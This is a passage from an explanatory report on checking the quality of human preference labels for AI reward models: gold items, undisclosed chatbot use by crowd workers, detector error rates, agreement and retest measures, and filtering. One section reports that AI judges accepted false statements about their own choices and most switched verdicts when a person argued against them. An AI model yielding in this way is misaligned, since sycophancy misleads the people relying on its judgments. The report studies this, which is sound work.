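For the Paris pair, p is 0.77 for answer B, so a fully careful labeler picks B 77 per cent of the time, and one who guesses on half the pairs picks it about 64 per cent of the time. If 99 per cent of careful people agree on a pair, the careful labeler scores 99 per cent and the one who guesses on half scores about 75. If careful people split evenly, both labelers score 50 per cent, and the item can't be used to measure effort. Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that gold items need clear answers and should look like the rest of the work, so that labelers treat them the same way.

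A vendor needs quite a few gold items to catch labelers who guess. A labeler who guesses on half the pairs has a 56 per cent chance of getting two clear gold items right, and about a 5 per cent chance of getting ten right. But a vendor that allows no mistakes on ten items will also fail about one fully careful labeler in ten. The paper recommends using a few tens of items, up to about a hundred, partly because labelers can learn to recognize a small set.

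To test the idea, Liu, Cai and colleagues recruited 90 people on Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Each person judged which answer was safer in nine pairs, two of which were gold items. Half of the participants got gold items that looked like the other pairs. The other half got the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular answer. Everyone could earn a bonus by getting both gold items right.

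| Type of gold item | Accuracy on other pairs, both gold items right | Accuracy on other pairs, at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like the other pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised items separated the two groups by 11 points, compared with 7 for the obvious ones. The experiment was small, and the other seven pairs had fairly clear answers too, so the gap might differ on hard or subjective pairs. The paper also suggests that disguised items may encourage careful work, but testing this would require a comparison with people who got no gold items.

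The way they chose the gold items is a more serious problem. They selected pairs where a reward model predicted the better answer with near certainty, because people usually agree with such predictions. A chatbot can probably also pick the better answer in these pairs, so the items can catch labelers who guess but not those who delegate the work to a chatbot.

### Second reviewers and bonuses

Vendors also have senior labelers or outside experts check a sample of the work. This is expensive when reasonable people disagree about the labels. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how many labels an expert must check to distinguish a careful labeler from one who sometimes guesses. For three of four preference datasets, the expert would have to check 100 to 500 labels per labeler to make the distinction with a reasonable error rate, even on very optimistic assumptions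 about the expert.

Their formula for agreement between labeler and expert shows why. Suppose that in each pair, 77 per cent of careful people, experts included, prefer the same answer. A careful labeler then agrees with the expert about 65 per cent of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs agrees about 62 per cent of the time. Telling the two apart with a 5 per cent risk of error in each direction takes roughly 3,000 checked labels. If the share is 99 per cent instead of 77, roughly 60 labels are enough.

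Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that a company with enough experts to check its labelers could have the experts label the data instead, but would then have to check the experts. They prefer to show labelers some pairs twice, which avoids comparing one person's taste with another's.

Some vendors may want to tie pay to these checks. In the economic theory that both papers use, a labeler who knows the rule for a bonus works just hard enough to pass. Extra gold items therefore help less than ordinary statistics would suggest. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares an all-or-nothing bonus with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. The developer loses something because it can't see effort directly. With n checked items, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus and 1/n under the steady scheme. Going from 25 to 100 items would cut the loss to about 42 per cent of its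 original size under the bonus and 25 per cent under the steady scheme.

These results assume that labelers rationally weigh money against effort. The experiment with 90 people can't confirm that a bonus makes labelers more careful, because all of them could earn it. A bonus for accuracy also rewards labelers for matching the preferences of whoever chose the gold items.

### Undisclosed AI use

Researchers began to measure AI use among online workers in 2023. According to Xu and Malkin, the first prominent study estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model to summarize text. A few weeks later, members of the same team repeated the task with 161 people on Prolific, and reported the results in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). They trained a classifier on summaries from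 before ChatGPT and on AI-written ones, and estimated that about 35 per cent of the new summaries were AI-written.

The AI-made summaries kept 40 per cent of the important keywords, compared with 31 per cent for the human ones, but they were also more alike. A developer who wants to know what a range of people prefer could therefore lose information even as the data appears to improve.

In October 2026, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues reached a very different conclusion in a much larger study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly, so they didn't have to guess from the finished work. They matched the times of the chats with 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies. A language model then judged whether ChatGPT's output had answered a question or materially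 contributed to the answer.

Workers had assistance with 7,100 submissions, or 1.00 per cent, and the rate showed no detectable rise between December 2022 and February 2026. Of the assisted submissions, 64.1 per cent came from 21 workers, who averaged about 217 each, compared with about seven each for the other 387 workers.

| Study | Workers and task | Evidence of AI use | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
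| First study, 2023 | Mechanical Turk, summarizing | Classifier and keystrokes | 33–46% of workers |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | 161 on Prolific, summarizing | Classifier | About 35% of summaries |
| Xu and Malkin | 50 on Prolific, survey | Copying and pasting, or own admission | 8% of participants |
| Xu and Malkin | 49 on Mechanical Turk, same survey | Same | 83.7% of participants |
| Sehgal and colleagues | 408 on Prolific, all kinds of studies | ChatGPT histories | 1.00% of submissions |

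Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. Veselovsky and colleagues deliberately chose work that is laborious for people and easy for a language model. The 127,000 studies included many kinds of questions, some of which would take longer to ask a chatbot than to answer. The platform matters too, as Xu and Malkin's two samples show.

Estimates of AI use also depend on whether researchers count workers or submissions. Of the 408 workers, 68.4 per cent had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 13.5 per cent had used it on 2 per cent or more of their submissions. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, about one in eight admitted they had ever used AI on a study.

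The methods can err in different ways. A classifier can mistake human writing for AI writing, and Xu and Malkin had no independent proof that the people they flagged had used AI. Sehgal and colleagues saw only ChatGPT histories, although 76.5 per cent of the people who shared them used another AI service more than once a month. But even if the histories missed three-quarters of all AI assistance, the true rate would be only 4 per cent.

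For ordinary research studies on Prolific, 1 per cent is a better starting estimate of AI use than 35 per cent. It may be too low for expert preference work, because AI assistance in the study of 408 workers was more common on longer and better-paid tasks, and Katya's first project consisted of well-paid tasks that each took hours. The link with higher pay is also some evidence against the idea that workers cheat mainly because they earn too little.

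### Bans and what happens to people who break them

A ban reduces AI use but doesn't end it. In a second experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, with 720 people, the estimated rate of AI use was 27.6 per cent without restrictions. It fell to 15.9 per cent when the researchers directly asked people not to use AI and displayed the text as an image, which made it harder to copy.

Technical barriers can backfire. Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another group on Mechanical Turk. They estimated that at least 27.5 per cent of this group may still have used AI, and 29.4 per cent gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. Disabling copying and pasting also removes one of the best signs of AI use.

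On Prolific, workers who used AI almost always got paid. Of the submissions that researchers either approved or rejected, they approved 99.6 per cent of the AI-assisted ones and 99.7 per cent of the others. For 60 of the AI-assisted submissions, the chats with the AI contained the study's instructions forbidding its use, and researchers approved and paid for all 60.

Customers who notice AI use are stricter. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from crowd workers and 44 had seen AI-written ones. Of those 44, 38.6 per cent had rejected submissions, while 29.5 per cent had taken no action against the workers. This suggests that payment is so rarely refused on Prolific partly because few customers notice. (Nine of the 155 researchers admitted to using AI to fill in the survey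 about AI use.)

Labelers on commercial projects can lose their jobs for using AI to do their work. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an investigation for 404 Media, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which employ more than ten thousand people. Two said that contractors had lost their jobs over AI use. One described it as "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP." Another admitted to using AI and showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work. A fourth person, who had worked for various AI companies, sometimes chose the worst answers on purpose.

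Two of the contractors had worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule. Neither Mercor nor the contractors gave a rate, so these accounts confirm that the problem exists in commercial work but not how common it is.

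Cox also obtained instructions for the contractors who review other people's work. The instructions forbid reviewers to use GPTZero or any other AI detector because "They are not reliable." Reviewers are told to judge the overall pattern instead of relying on one clue, and not to explain to labelers why they suspect AI use, since that would help labelers hide it.

Reviewers look for signs such as repetitive words, typical AI punctuation and very fast work. Speed is a doubtful sign because the findings on it conflict. In the experiment with 720 people, those who admitted using AI took 21.9 per cent less time than the others. In Xu and Malkin's survey, however, suspected users took longer (a median of about ten minutes instead of six, although the difference could be due to chance), and Sehgal and colleagues also found more AI assistance in submissions that took longer. In the Paris example,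 labeler L-0907 finished in 12 seconds, which is enough to read two very short answers.

### What an alarm from a detector is worth

The reviewers' instructions make more sense given how often a detector's flags can be wrong when AI-made work is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of AI-made work and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human work. If a vendor runs it on 10,000 pieces, of which 1 per cent are AI-made, it flags 90 of the 100 AI-made pieces and 495 of the 9,900 human ones. Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15 per cent, are right, so a vendor that dismissed a labeler after every flag would mostly be dismissing honest people.

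If 35 per cent of the work is AI-made, the same detector flags 3,150 of the 3,500 AI-made pieces and 325 of the 6,500 human ones, so about 91 per cent of the flagged pieces are AI-made. The detector's error rates are the same in both cases, but a vendor that doesn't know how common AI use is among its labelers can't tell how likely a flagged piece is to be AI-made.

A detection rate of 90 per cent is optimistic for the hardest cases. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, had AI agents fill in whole surveys while imitating real respondents. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the best existing detectors caught 12 per cent of these surveys on average. Their own method, which compares features such as answer length across a person's whole survey, caught 27.7 per cent.

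| Share of AI-made work caught, with 5% false alarms | Alarms that are right if 1% is AI-made | Alarms that are right if 35% is AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15% | 91% |
| 27.7% | 5% | 75% |
| 12% | 2% | 56% |

Adding up the alarms for each labeler makes weak evidence more useful. With the 90 per cent detector, an honest labeler who writes 200 comments would set off about 10 false alarms, while one who has AI write half of them would set off about 95 alarms. Because a few people seem to do most of the undisclosed AI work, finding them could help remove much of it. Without its 21 heaviest users, the group of 408 would have had an assistance rate of 0.40 per cent. The alarm estimates assume that false alarms occur at random. A labeler whose own writing resembles a chatbot's could set off far more than 10, so a person should look at the work before anyone loses a job.

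### When there is no text to inspect

All of these text detectors need writing to examine, so they can't check a bare preference label. "B is slightly better" looks the same whether a person or a chatbot decided it. Prolific's optional AI detector screens only open-ended answers, but labelers evidently use chatbots for other tasks too. Of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, 52.6 per cent involved choices, ratings or other short exact answers. In 55.1 per cent, ChatGPT supplied content for something subjective or personal, such as an attitude or a preference.

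Asking labelers to explain each choice, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer3-Preference, gives reviewers text to read, but it also adds the kind of writing task that tempts people to use AI. An AI-written explanation doesn't prove that AI made the choice, because the labeler may have made it themselves and used a chatbot only to write the explanation.

Session records can help, but the usual rules need changing for preference work. One of Xu and Malkin's rules flagged people who copied text out of the survey and pasted other text in. A labeler who copies both answers into a chatbot only has to click A or B afterwards, so the vendor would see copying but no pasting. Photographing the screen with a phone would leave no trace on the computer. Counting switches to other browser tabs doesn't solve this either, because it produced many false alarms and many misses in the drone survey, and labelers may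 have good reason to leave the page to check a fact.

For important data, a developer could pay some labelers to judge a random sample of the remotely labeled pairs in a supervised room without phones or chatbots. If the remote labels match a popular chatbot's choices much more often than the supervised labels do, the remote labelers may be using that chatbot. The comparison is fair only if both groups have similar backgrounds and the same instructions, and it is more likely to reveal widespread AI use than use by a few people.

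## Measuring whether the labels are reliable

A labeler who works alone and reads both answers carefully can still choose one that few other people would choose, or that they wouldn't choose again a week later. Researchers can measure agreement by giving the same pair of answers to several labelers, and consistency by giving it to the same labeler again later.

### Agreement and chance

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two labelers choose the same answer. Suppose two labelers agree on 70 of 100 pairs. One picks the first answer 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. If they chose without reading, both would pick the first answer on 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 per cent of the pairs and the second on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent, so they would agree on half the pairs by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got from chance towards perfect agreement:

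κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two labelers.

If a project shows the two answers in random order, labelers usually pick each position about half the time, and kappa is then roughly twice the raw agreement, minus one. Correcting for chance agreement matters more when one label dominates. Two safety reviewers who each mark 90 per cent of answers as harmless would agree on 82 per cent of them by chance, so a raw agreement of 90 per cent gives a kappa of only 0.44.

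Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha pools all the labels to calculate how much disagreement to expect by chance, and it works with any number of labelers, even if each judged only some of the pairs. In the example, 110 of the 200 labels favor the first answer, so the expected disagreement is just under 50 per cent. Alpha is also about 0.4.

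On a scale with several steps, alpha and weighted kappa can count small disagreements less than large ones. With the common quadratic weights, ratings four points apart count 16 times as much as ratings one point apart.

*Rating Roulette* (2025) gives 0.8 as the commonly accepted threshold for good agreement. Careful labelers can fall far below it when their tastes differ. Two careful people agree on pairs like the Paris one about 65 per cent of the time, so a dataset of such pairs would have a kappa of about 0.29 even with no careless labels.

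### Why published figures can't be compared

Published agreement figures for preference data range from slightly above chance to nearly perfect. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, reported agreement for the predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference, and *Diverging Preferences* (2024) recalculated it differently. de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, had new labelers judge 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's 2022 HH-RLHF dataset. *TaP* (2025) measured agreement on 300 pairs, and *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* measured it on 5,651 pairs of long research reports.

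| Data | What labelers judged | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, 2022 (history) | Which chatbot answer is better | Raw agreement between researchers and labelers | 63% |
| HH-RLHF sample, relabeled 2025 | Which answer is more helpful | Alpha | 0.25 |
| HelpSteer2, 2024 (history) | How helpful each answer is | Weighted kappa | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer2, recalculated 2024 (history) | Gap between the two answers' ratings | Weighted kappa | 0.389 |
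| MultiPref, 2024 (history) | Which answer is better, and how clearly | Weighted kappa | 0.268 |
| TaP, 2025 | Which answer is better | Raw agreement | Just under 80% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | Which answer is better, from −3 to +3 | Weighted kappa | 0.890 |
| Research reports, 2026 | Which report is better | Raw agreement; Fleiss's kappa | 71.4%; 0.428 |

Much of the difference between the reliability scores for HelpSteer3-Preference and MultiPref can come from what the developers removed before calculating them, so the scores don't show that HelpSteer3-Preference's labels are three times as good.

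For HelpSteer2, weighted kappa for helpfulness was initially 0.465. NVIDIA and its vendor then clarified the instructions for difficult cases, which may have improved the labels. They also added two labelers when the first three disagreed strongly, kept the three closest ratings, and removed the work of people who often disagreed with others. Kappa rose to 0.706, then to 0.791 after they dropped the roughly 10 per cent of samples on which labelers still disagreed widely. Together, these exclusions removed about half of all the ratings, and the published figures don't show how much of the rise came from better labeling.

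Keeping only the labels that agree most closely can produce high agreement even when the labels are random. If five labelers each flip a coin to choose between two answers, at least three will always choose the same one, so a developer who keeps three matching labels per pair will report perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on NVIDIA's finer scale, but the 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference was also calculated after such filtering, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the filters are among the reasons for it. Similarly, for *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had three PhD students label pairs of texts, images, videos and sounds, and discarded 15 per cent for conflicting preferences after removing 23 per cent for invalid criteria. High agreement on the remaining pairs would be weak evidence of how hard the original task was.

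The two HelpSteer2 figures show how much measured agreement depends on whether it is calculated for ratings or preferences. Two labelers may give each answer similar ratings and still disagree about which is better. The recalculation also covered about 12,000 pairs, more than the 10,681 in NVIDIA's final dataset, so it probably included some that NVIDIA had dropped.

Weighting can understate disagreements that matter in training. If one labeler marks a pair +1 and another marks it −1, weighted kappa counts this as a fairly small disagreement. But a reward model trained only on the sign of the score would be trained toward opposite preferences by the two labels.

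The agreement rate also depends on how ties are counted. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas from AI systems and gave the same verdict 44 per cent of the time. They chose opposite sides in 10 per cent of cases, and in the remaining 46 per cent one person saw a tie and the other didn't. A study could accurately report 44 per cent agreement, or 90 per cent if it counted only opposite choices as disagreement.

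Agreement varies by subject even within one project. For the research reports, kappa was 0.503 on law and regulation but 0.348 on the arts. A model can match individual labels more often than two people agree with each other, so the study is wrong to call its raw agreement of 71.4 per cent a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels. If 83 per cent of people preferred the same report in every pair, two people would agree about 72 per cent of the time, while a model that always chose the more popular report would match 83 per cent of individual labels.

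Low agreement alone doesn't show why labelers disagreed, but a record of how they read can help. de Langis and colleagues blurred the text so that their 300 participants had to uncover it with the mouse. Labelers who disagreed had read slightly more slowly and switched between the answers more often, but they hadn't read a smaller share of the words. This suggests that the disagreement came more from hard choices than from skimming, at least with this unusual way of reading.

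### Asking the same person again

Test-retest consistency is how often a labeler gives the same label when shown the same pair again. A labeler can be perfectly consistent and still disagree with most colleagues. Someone who picks at random will match their earlier choice about half the time.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) reported a retest in which people judged answers to their own questions. Each pair contained one answer that drew on personal information about the user and one that didn't. Ten people returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

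| Original choice | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These people knew better than anyone what they had wanted from the chatbot, so ignorance of the user's needs can't explain the changes. But the sample is small, so the margin of error on the 68 per cent is more than ten points either way, and the gap between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance. Some of the 24 changes may have been moves to "about the same", which the scale allowed, rather than reversals.

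Even if all were reversals, the result wouldn't mean that 32 per cent of the labels were wrong. A person who picks their usual favorite 80 per cent of the time will, if asked twice, make the same choice in 68 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The Bradley-Terry model allows for this inconsistency, and with enough labels a reward model can still learn which answer people usually prefer.

The study responded by testing its reward model only on the 291 pairs with a strong preference, out of 673 where people preferred one answer to the other. The model was 72.8 per cent accurate on those 291 pairs. This is a reasonable way to get a clearer test, but the result doesn't show how accurate the model is on the slight preferences, which made up more than half of the 673.

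Other retests used ratings, so their results aren't directly comparable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were, then saw some pairs again in reverse order. They repeated their exact rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity.

Consistent labels can still be wrong. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) found that an AI model reproduced its own judgments of research papers more reliably than people did, but warned that a model can repeat the same bias every time. AI judges can also be inconsistent. In *Rating Roulette*, the most reliable model on a set of chatbot answers gave the same judgment in all three runs only 61.3 per cent of the time.

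### When someone secretly swaps the choice

Psychologists have shown that people often fail to notice when an experimenter swaps the photograph of a face they chose for the one they rejected. In *Aligning to Illusions* (March 2026), Wu tried this with preference labeling. Fifty people on Prolific each judged 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After half of their choices, a new page showed only the selected answer and asked for a reason. On four of these ten pages, the rejected answer appeared instead, under a heading that said the participant had selected it.

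Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 per cent, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. People's reasons for swapped answers were as long as their other reasons and took about as long to write.

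This doesn't mean that 91 per cent of preference labels are unreliable, because in an ordinary project nobody swaps the answers, and the labeler records the label before explaining it. Some participants also noticed swaps without saying so at the time. Nine never objected during the task but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, and some of the reasons participants gave fitted their original choice better than the answer on the screen. Participants matched the original HH-RLHF labels only 56.1 per cent of the time, which suggests that the answers in many pairs were similar in quality. People might notice swaps more often if one answer were clearly better.

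The experiment is better evidence about written reasons. People can write a fluent defense of an answer they rejected, so an auditor can't rely on explanations like those NVIDIA collected to confirm that the recorded label is right. If a software fault showed labelers the wrong answer on the explanation page, their comments might not reveal it.

Wu ran a parallel test on fifteen AI judges, with 200 pairs of answers each. After the judge chose an answer and gave its reasons, the experimenter congratulated it for choosing the other one. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5 per cent of cases, while the other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33 per cent.

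The models had an advantage over the people because their original choice and reasons were still in the conversation. When Wu had them give their initial choice without reasons, acceptance of the false statement rose significantly in four of the fifteen models. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Six models still almost always caught the error, so not all AI judges depend on rereading their own reasons.

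Most of the models Wu tested changed their choices when challenged. When the experimenter correctly stated the model's choice but argued that the other answer was much better, the median model switched in 91.4 per cent of cases. This median covers thirteen models because a coding error spoiled the test for two. These models are now dated. An AI judge in a labeling project also normally judges each pair once, with nobody arguing against it, so the pressure test matters mainly where judges discuss their verdicts with people or other models.

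### Labels without a preference behind them

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that developers have spent too much effort on combining labels and too little on asking whether the labels express preferences at all. It draws on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. These people seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway.

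Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of response and illustrate them with PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers on a scale up to 100. They found 44 cases where the same person scored identical answers from the same model at least 15 points apart.

| Type | What is behind the label | One person's scores for the same answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only a wish to complete the task | Friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
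| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot from whatever stands out | Neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Misreading or confusion about the task | Reply that only repeats the question: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps still unsettled | Reply that agrees with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 |

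They propose four tests of consistency:

- over time: the labeler judges the same item again later, which can expose non-attitudes
- across wordings: the labeler judges two versions with the same meaning, which can expose constructed preferences
- across orders: the labeler sees the two answers in reverse order, which can expose careless choices
- across related items: the labeler judges several items that involve the same value, which can show whether they hold a coherent position

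None of these tests can detect that two labelers understand the instructions differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can pass them all.

The 44 PRISM cases show that such instability exists, but Ghafouri and colleagues classified only the inconsistent cases and acknowledge that they can't estimate a rate for the whole dataset. They also inferred each case's type mostly from its content. They assumed that nobody has a real preference about a greeting, which helps explain why they classified all 18 cases with greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. A slip of the mouse or a moment's inattention would look the same. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, but those people could still lapse on a particular item.

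The test across wordings used *PluriHarms* (2026), in which people in the US rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. For three pairs of prompts that the authors considered equivalent, 16.7 per cent of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of the request.

A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and it is debatable whether the two reactor prompts are. One asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asks how to maximize power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. The average rating was 15 points lower for the second, so many people may have seen a real difference. For two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, only 5 per cent of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart.

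### Who disappears when a developer filters for consistency

In the paper, removing the most inconsistent labelers reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of the PluriHarms prompts. This sounds as if unreliable labelers had decided nearly one verdict in five.

For this result, Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency without a retest. They sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, and divided this by the variation in random groups of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings were no more alike within a theme than across themes.

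But prompts within a theme can differ greatly in severity. A person who gives 10 to a mild prompt about animal cruelty and 90 to a graphic one raises their ratio, while someone who gives both 90 lowers it. The measure can therefore penalize people for making sensible distinctions.

Filtering raters by consistency also selects them by opinion. The more consistent half rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. The paper interprets this as inconsistency biasing the data towards permissive judgments, but it could equally mean that the filter removes people with permissive views. No correct harm ratings exist to decide between these interpretations, and the paper leaves open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

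The comparison also doesn't show how many verdicts would change if a developer kept a random half of the labelers. In the simulation, five randomly chosen people voted on each prompt. Drawing them only from the more consistent half reversed 17 verdicts, but drawing them only from the less consistent half also reversed 11. Some close verdicts would probably change whichever half was kept. The paper doesn't explain how 18.6 per cent follows from these counts.

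Age, ethnicity, income, religion and political views predicted almost none of the inconsistency among the 97 people in that analysis, which is some evidence that filtering does not silence particular groups. But a filter can still remove a minority opinion without changing the demographic mix. A shift of 13 points towards strictness is a policy change for a company deciding what its chatbot should refuse.

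The argument is most convincing for value-laden questions and close calls. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and the October retest supports this. They also accept that a person who chooses one answer in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn. Even labelers with no preference do limited damage if they choose at random, because the reward model then correctly learns roughly equal scores for the two answers. They do more harm if they share a habit, such as choosing the longer answer.

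Developers can measure much of this cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each labeler's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. For a project with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5 per cent adds $250 to a cost of $5,000.

They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per labeler, but that is too few to judge an individual fairly. With 20 repeated pairs and a pass mark of 12 matches, about a quarter of labelers who choose at random would pass, and about one in six labelers as consistent as those in the October study would fail. The repeats are more useful when pooled to estimate how stable the labels are for each topic or strength of preference.

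A developer who filters labels can compare those removed with those kept. If both groups show similar preferences, the filter has probably removed mostly noise. If the removed labels are clearly more permissive than those kept, or favor shorter answers, the developer is also choosing between opinions and should record that choice in the dataset's lineage.

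## Deciding what to do when labelers disagree

Even after a developer removes careless and inconsistent labels, labelers will still firmly disagree on some pairs. If three of five labelers prefer answer A, the developer can record A as better, record it as slightly better, mark the pair as contested, or leave the pair out. The best choice depends on why the labelers disagreed.

### Finding the cause

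Whether a disagreement reflects an error depends partly on the task. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) distinguishes tasks by how much labelers have to draw on their own beliefs. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so any other answer is an error. Deciding what a blurry image shows leaves some room for doubt. Judging whether a remark is sexist depends on personal experience, so Kraus and Kroll expect a range of answers and want developers to keep it. But people also make mistakes on subjective tasks, so developers still have to examine the disagreements themselves, starting with the causes that are easiest to check.

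| Possible cause | Test | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing label | Separate a tie, "cannot judge" and no response | Correct the record |
| Mistake | Show the pair to the same labelers again, and have an expert check the facts | Correct or drop the label |
| Unclear instructions | Ask labelers how they read the criterion, then relabel a sample with clearer wording | Revise the instructions and relabel |
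| Ambiguous prompt | Add the missing detail and see whether labelers converge | Train the model to ask, or to cover both readings |
| Taste or values | Look for a stable pattern in each person's choices | Keep the votes and choose a rule for combining them |

Missing labels can look like disagreement. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), one labeler named a main emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items. Much of that labeler's apparent disagreement with the others therefore came from blanks.

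Repeated pairs don't reveal unclear instructions, so Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing labelers, or looking for items on which one group differs from the other labelers despite mostly agreeing with them elsewhere. It matters whether labelers disagree because they have different values or because an instruction was badly worded, since a chatbot that adapts to each user is a sensible response only in the first case.

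To test for differences of taste, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used regression to find which qualities best predicted each labeler's overall choice. One labeler favored texts from reasoning models 70 to 80 per cent of the time on most qualities, while another chose them only 36.7 per cent of the time overall. The labelers weighed the qualities differently but coherently. Their coherence is good evidence against random clicking, but a labeler who always picks the longer answer to save effort would also produce a coherent pattern.

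### What people disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* examined two datasets whose creators had kept the individual labels. Leaving aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, labelers took opposite sides on 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. Labelers had strong preferences on both sides for 11 and 15 per cent of pairs, respectively. The paper also assigned causes to samples of these disagreements. A disagreement could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100.

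| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

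One ambiguous prompt was an instruction to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer the chatbot introduced itself as a server, and in the other it printed the line where a user would type a command.

The study concludes that most disagreement comes from individual taste and not from labeling errors. Its evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because the authors inferred the causes from the texts. If a labeler clicked at random on a pair with one long and one short answer, the result would probably be classified as a disagreement about length. The last row doesn't measure careless labeling either, since it covers mistakes in the answers, which labelers may have missed or weighed differently. Three authors classified 50 pairs from each dataset to check the categories, and their agreement was moderate (a kappa of about 0.6). Showing the same pairs to the same labelers again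 would be a better test of how much of the disagreement comes from taste.

### What pooling does to a split vote

Suppose 60 per cent of labelers slightly prefer answer A, which is worth one unit more to them than answer B. The other 40 per cent find A harmful and would lose five units. If the developer pools all the labels, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model sets the score gap to match:

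r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

The average effect of giving people A instead of B is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4

The reward model therefore scores A higher even though A does more harm than good. A's average effect turns negative once more than one person in six finds it harmful, but pooled votes favor A until half of people do. Hiring more labelers only gives a more precise estimate of the 60 per cent who prefer A.

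Training can magnify even a small gap like 0.41. If a language model starts out equally likely to write A or B and is trained fully on this gap with the β of 0.1 from the DPO example, it will end up writing A about 98 per cent of the time. This happens because training raises the odds of 1.5 to 1 to the tenth power.

Recording the strength of each preference helps only if the developer keeps that information. Suppose three labelers mark A as slightly better and two mark B as much better. The average mark favors B, but NVIDIA's rule of keeping the three closest marks would discard both marks for B and favor A.

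### Hidden context and the Borda count

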